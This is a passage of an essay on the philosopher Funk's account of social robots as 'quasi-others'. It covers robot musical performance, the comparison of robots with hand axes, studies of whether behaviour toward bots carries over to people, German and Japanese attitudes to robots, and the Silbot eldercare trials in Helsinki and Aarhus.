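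Listeners' beliefs about the player also affect what they hear. Sudhoff, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026), in *From Score to Sound*, played 132 people pairs of short cello clips and asked which came from a robot. People answered correctly 73% of the time overall, but non-musicians were right only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The robot was harder to identify because the pieces were for beginners, both players used only open strings, and the researchers cut out the noise the robot made when it changed strings. In another part of the study, people rated the same clip about half a point higher out of five when they believed a human had played it. Someone who says that a robot's playing lacks feeling may therefore be reacting partly to the belief that a robot is playing.

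A computer program provides the most direct test of whether a machine can interpret a score. *Pianist Transformer* (You, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained first on a huge collection of digital piano music and then on scores paired with human performances. From a score, the model sets the timing, loudness, note lengths and pedalling. The researchers tested it on pieces they had left out of the second stage of training. In a listening study with 39 usable responses, people could not reliably tell its performances from human ones. The model has no hands, but an engineer could in principle use its output to guide a robot that has them, and nobody would have decided how the robot should play that piece.

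Machines can already produce articulation that many listeners accept as a musician's, though trained pianists can still hear what is wrong with at least one robot's playing. If Funk meant that a robot's playing would always sound mechanical, the evidence from ordinary listeners hearing short excerpts is against him. But his reason concerns the player. A student who copies a Rubinstein recording down to the last pause may sound wonderful without interpreting anything. Funk also points out that a pianist plays the same sonata differently depending on the day, the audience and how adventurous they feel. A program can vary its performances too, but a listener can't tell from a fifteen-second clip why it played one way and not another.

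A piano lesson would be a better test. A teacher who dislikes how a robot plays the opening of the Moonlight Sonata could play the phrase differently, without speaking. The teacher would then listen for whether the robot changed its playing as they meant and used what it had learned in a piece they had not worked on together. A robot that could do this would be responding to the teacher as a "you" within a musical tradition.

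## What early tools, cultures and studies of robot users show

A piano teacher who corrects a robot by playing a phrase differently is treating it as a pupil. Funk thinks social robots have no point of view of their own, but he expects people to treat them this way, and he expects the robots to change human knowledge as a result. He develops the idea by comparing robots with the first stone tools, and German attitudes to robots with Japanese ones. He also draws from it a prediction that psychologists can test.

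### How a robot becomes a "you"

Don Ihde distinguished four ways in which people relate to technology. They look through a pair of glasses and soon stop noticing them. They read a thermometer to find out about the weather. They forget about the central heating as long as it works. And they address some machines as if they were other beings, for example when a driver pleads with a car on a cold morning. Ihde called this last way an alterity relation, from the Latin word for "other", in which the machine is a quasi-other.

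Unlike the car, a social robot replies. Coeckelbergh, whom Funk quotes at length in his chapter in Funk and Irrgang, observed that people had begun to talk to robots as well as about them. He argued that when people say "you" to a robot, they help to make it a quasi-other, which is more than a stand-in for somebody else. For example, a patient who thanks a robot for the tea is addressing the robot itself, rather than a person on the other end, as when a patient talks to a doctor through a screen on wheels.

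Funk connects this with what he calls the mirror effect. Ihde had written that people who see other human beings recognise their shapes and refer back to themselves, and Funk thinks robots can prompt something similar. For example, a man who has to say everything twice to a robot may realise that he mumbles. He could have learned the same from a neighbour. The robot does not need a point of view for this, because the man draws the conclusion himself.

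Engineers also use robots as mirrors, because to build a machine that can hold a conversation, they have to work out what a conversation involves. According to Rathmann's *Cultural difference in Robotics* (2013), Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds very lifelike androids in Japan, also sees robotics research as a kind of mirror. Coeckelbergh adds that Western thinkers usually use such mirrors to find out what people are not. They once distinguished human beings from gods and animals, and now distinguish them from robots.

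None of this settles whether people can empathise with a robot as they do with each other. Tamborini (2024) introduces two accounts of this question in *Die Philosophie der Bio-Robotik*. Philipp Schmidt starts from phenomenological theories of how people experience one another through their bodies, and questions whether a robot is a being with experiences, with whom people could make social contact. Thomas Fuchs asks whether people can communicate with robots and AI systems and grant them a quasi-personal status. He also asks what it would mean for people's self-understanding if they stopped distinguishing simulated encounters from real ones.

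Schmidt's question is about the robot, and if the answer is no, someone who empathises with it is mistaken. Fuchs's question about self-understanding would remain even if everybody agreed that robots feel nothing. This second question is closer to Funk's concern, since Funk has already denied that robots have a perspective and wants to know how they affect people.

### The hand axe and the social robot

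In his 2018 chapter, Funk compares the social robot with the hand axe. Both belong to material culture, but for Funk the most important difference is that the robot responds. A hand axe does not respond when someone throws it away in anger. People can use an axe to communicate, for instance by raising it as a threat, but then the response comes from the person they are threatening.

Funk looks to prehistory because he thinks humans developed their technical and social abilities together. Walking upright freed their hands for using tools and carrying babies, and allowed richer gestures. He counts relations to others among the causes of human evolution. For him, these relations include dealings with other people, the belief that trees or stones have souls, and the use of tools and body decoration.

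Funk's clearest example of culture shaping biology is milk. Early herders kept animals for it, and their communities developed the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Funk expects social robots to become part of material culture, as milk did, and so to influence human evolution.

The comparison with milk is only partly convincing. The ability to digest lactose spread over thousands of years because people who had it left more descendants, and nobody has shown that robots affect who has children. Funk's more modest description of robots, as a part of the environment that provokes people to adapt creatively, is much easier to believe. People can learn to speak slowly and avoid jokes around a robot in an afternoon, without any genetic change.

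The evidence about early tools is also limited, because social behaviour rarely leaves fossils. Footprints can show that early hominids walked on two legs. Archaeologists also give copies of ancient tools to skilled craftspeople and draw conclusions from how the tools handle, a method that suits Funk's interest in bodily knowledge. A craftsman can learn how well an axe cuts by using a copy, but not whether its first owner used it to threaten people.

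Funk himself describes accounts of human origins as stories that researchers tell about their own past and check against fossils. He repeats the paleoanthropologist Friedemann Schrenk's remark that there are at least as many family trees as paleoanthropologists. Comparing a social robot with a hand axe therefore helps him describe what is new about the robot, but gives him little evidence of how it will affect people.

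### Being a body and having one

Funk uses a scheme of three layers to say which part of human knowing a robot affects:

- **Implicit layer:** skills, intuition, perception, movement and emotion.
- **Explicit layer:** propositions, abstractions and visualisations, such as a proof in geometry.
- **Positional layer:** imagination, reflection from several points of view, and a person's double relation to their own body.

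The five forms of knowledge from 2014 fit into this scheme fairly easily. Movement, perception and emotion belong to the implicit layer, propositions to the explicit layer, and reflection to the positional layer, alongside the perspectives. Funk holds that robots lack the unity these layers have in a person's bodily action.

The idea of a double relation to the body comes from the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner. He held that a person is a lived body and also has that body as a physical thing. Funk explains this with the piano again. A practised pianist becomes one with the instrument and does not think about the fingers. But the pianist can also step back, decide to get better at the blues, and train the fingers for it. Funk argues that nobody could acquire a new skill without that distance.

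A deep bass note from an amplifier affects the implicit layer, because people feel it in the stomach and move to it without knowing what their muscles are doing. Funk says social robots affect the positional layer. Suppose a woman's household robot keeps misunderstanding her. She starts to listen to her own voice as something she has and can adjust, and she trains herself to give short, loud instructions. After a few months she no longer notices that she does it.

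Funk predicts that the abilities people learn with social robots will affect how they deal with "real human beings". The woman might start giving her husband short, loud instructions too. Funk does not say which habits will carry over, how long they will last or whether they will do harm, so his prediction is hard to refute. But researchers can at least test whether any habits carry over.

### Do habits learned with machines carry over to people?

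*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that people behaved less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards human partners. For example, they shared less in dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. This difference was medium to large. People also felt that artificial partners were less socially present, but only slightly. "Quasi-other" is a good name for a partner that seems almost as present as a person but is treated less generously.

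The best test of carry-over comes from Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*. In two preregistered experiments, 4,171 adults in the United States played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates.

Every participant first played ten rounds with a partner whom the researchers introduced as either a bot or a person. In both cases, a simple program made the partner's choices. Depending on the group, the program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played "tit for tat", copying the other player's last move. The participants then played with a new partner, who really was a person.

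Participants who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the other participants in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second. At those odds, someone who would otherwise cooperate in 60% of rounds would cooperate in about 42% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

The smaller effect is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real, which may explain some of the drop. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger stopped matching people whose first partners were of the same kind, and the overall difference in suspicion disappeared.

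The first partner's behavior also mattered. In the second experiment, people whose first partner had cooperated or played tit for tat began the next game more cooperatively than people whose partner had chosen at random, but this difference was gone by about the fifth round. People whose first partner had always defected started the next game normally, but from the fourth round they cooperated less than those who had met the random player. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that these effects were weaker after a bot than after a supposed person.

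This is close to what Funk predicted, since people took a way of playing they had learned with a machine and used it with a human. The general drop after playing with a bot fits his account less well. Both groups had faced the same programs, so the drop must come from what people believed about their partner. Part of it seems to begin before the first move. In the second experiment, people who had just been told to expect a bot felt less empathy for their partner before it had given any answers they could learn from. This lower empathy partly accounted for their lower cooperation later.

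Because everybody played a first game, the design also cannot show whether the bot made people less cooperative than usual or the supposed person made them more so. The bots had no voice or body, while Funk is thinking of robots that talk and gesture. A few minutes of play also cannot show what years with a household robot would do. The effect might grow, or people might learn to treat the two kinds of partner differently.

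Robots with bodies can affect how people get on with each other, at least while the robot is there. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot called NAO commented while two people made decisions together. The two people felt closer to each other when the robot gave positive feedback, and more distant when it kept disagreeing in increasingly strong terms.

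Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans*, suggest that robots can also help by drawing attention to considerate acts that people might otherwise miss. Both findings support the idea that a robot can change the relation between an "I" and a human "you", but neither is evidence of a habit that people keep when the robot is absent.

A bad experience with a robot need not lead to bad behaviour, either. Erel, Carsenti and Zuckerman chose to study exclusion by robots in *A Carryover Effect in HRI* because psychologists already knew that being left out can make people more prosocial afterwards. If exclusion by a robot works the same way, a robot that ignores someone at breakfast could make them friendlier at the office. Funk's prediction covers both this case and the woman who shouts at her husband, which is a reason to want a more specific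 prediction.

### Germany, Japan and the souls of robots

Funk's comparison of Germany and Japan concerns what people bring to their encounters with robots, whereas carry-over concerns what they take away. People live with robots in different ways, even though the physics of robots is the same everywhere and, as Funk notes in Funk and Irrgang, conferences and online journals are spreading the skill of building and repairing them. He cites Coeckelbergh's impression that Europeans tend to think of robots as slaves, while Japanese people tend to think of them as companions.

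One reason Funk gives is religion. Christianity taught Europeans to see human beings as made in the image of God, and stones, trees and robots as things without souls. In Shinto, the native religion of Japan, objects can have souls, so perhaps a robot can too. Rathmann adds that Christians regard God as the creator of all life, so a person who tries to create a living being intrudes on God's work.

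He finds the same contrast in popular culture. In Western stories machines rebel, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) to *Terminator*, while in Japanese stories robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon help people. The examples are selective. Coeckelbergh points to friendly Western robots such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, and one of Rathmann's own Japanese examples is *Gundam*, a series about a war fought with giant robots.

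Funk also quotes an economic explanation from the Japanese computer scientist Toyoaki Nishida, who suggests that Japan's enthusiasm for robots may come more from a shortage of young workers in an ageing society than from culture and religion. According to Rathmann, Japan has a very low birth rate and strict limits on immigration, and its economics ministry named robotics as one of seven key industries. Germany is ageing too, so ageing cannot be the whole explanation. Immigration may explain the difference. Funk cites Irrgang's blunt remark that the Japanese work with robots and other nations with cheap immigrants.

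Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can show that culture causes people to accept robots. He says that the data are missing and that the attempt to prove such a cause is itself questionable. He would rather treat the stories about Shinto and mechanical dolls as ways people make sense of themselves and their machines. The cultural explanation may also be partly a product of labour policy. Coeckelbergh cites the researcher Cosima Wagner, who argued that the image of a nation that had always loved robots helped to justify Japan's technological ambitions after the war and made robots easier to accept than foreign workers.

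The surveys that Coeckelbergh cites do not support a sharp contrast. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found in 2007 that Japanese people were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. In 2009 Karl MacDorman and colleagues found similar attitudes among university staff in Japan and the United States, but university staff may differ from their compatriots, and the study did not compare Japan with Germany. Both surveys are better evidence than a list of films, but they date from before people could hold a fluent conversation with a machine, so they are a poor guide to attitudes today.

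Animism, the belief that things have souls, also complicates Funk's comparison of the axe and the robot. In 2014 he wrote that treating a robot as a being with a soul may look irrational to modern science, but is "not irrational" for users with an animistic background. In 2018 he said that hand axes involve no quasi-other, and added in a note that he was excluding animistic positions. He had to, because someone who believes that tools have spirits might well experience an axe as another being. Coeckelbergh reports that people in Japan take broken tools to the temple. Yet the 2018 chapter also lists belief in the souls of trees and stones among the causes of human evolution, so Funk cannot leave such beliefs out of prehistory altogether.

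He could resolve the difficulty by saying that an axe responds only to people who already believe it has a spirit, while a robot responds to everyone. This would keep the distinction between the two tools without calling anybody irrational.

### A Korean robot in Helsinki and Aarhus

The robot Silbot is an example of a machine that moved between cultures. The Korean Institute of Science and Technology built the egg-shaped robot to teach English to schoolchildren, with a teacher controlling it from another room. The institute later reprogrammed it to lead mental exercises for older people. Volunteers in Helsinki and Aarhus tried these exercises between autumn 2011 and February 2012. Researchers who visited both sites and interviewed the people involved describe the trials in the same 2018 volume as Funk's chapter.

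The Finnish team decided that Silbot was not reliable enough and could not replace human instructors. Project members and users also found it expensive and hard to adjust. Some of the older Finns found its exaggerated facial expressions childish, though its Korean designers thought clear expressions were important for winning trust.

In Denmark the robot Silbot scolded people who took too long over an exercise and suggested that they were drunk. The Danes kept using it anyway, but they shortened the 90-minute sessions, asked for more time to answer and reported the faults to Korea. Silbot's program later included stories about Viking kings and runic stones, and popular Danish ballads for people to memorise.

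The Danish team concluded that the robot needed to fit Danish culture better. Different tastes may well explain the trouble with the facial expressions, but the insults probably had more to do with poor translation. A Korean pensioner would probably also dislike being told by a robot that he was drunk. Funk is right that people can live with the same machine in different ways, but here the Finns and the Danes made opposite decisions about the same robot, and both would count as Western in any comparison with Japan.
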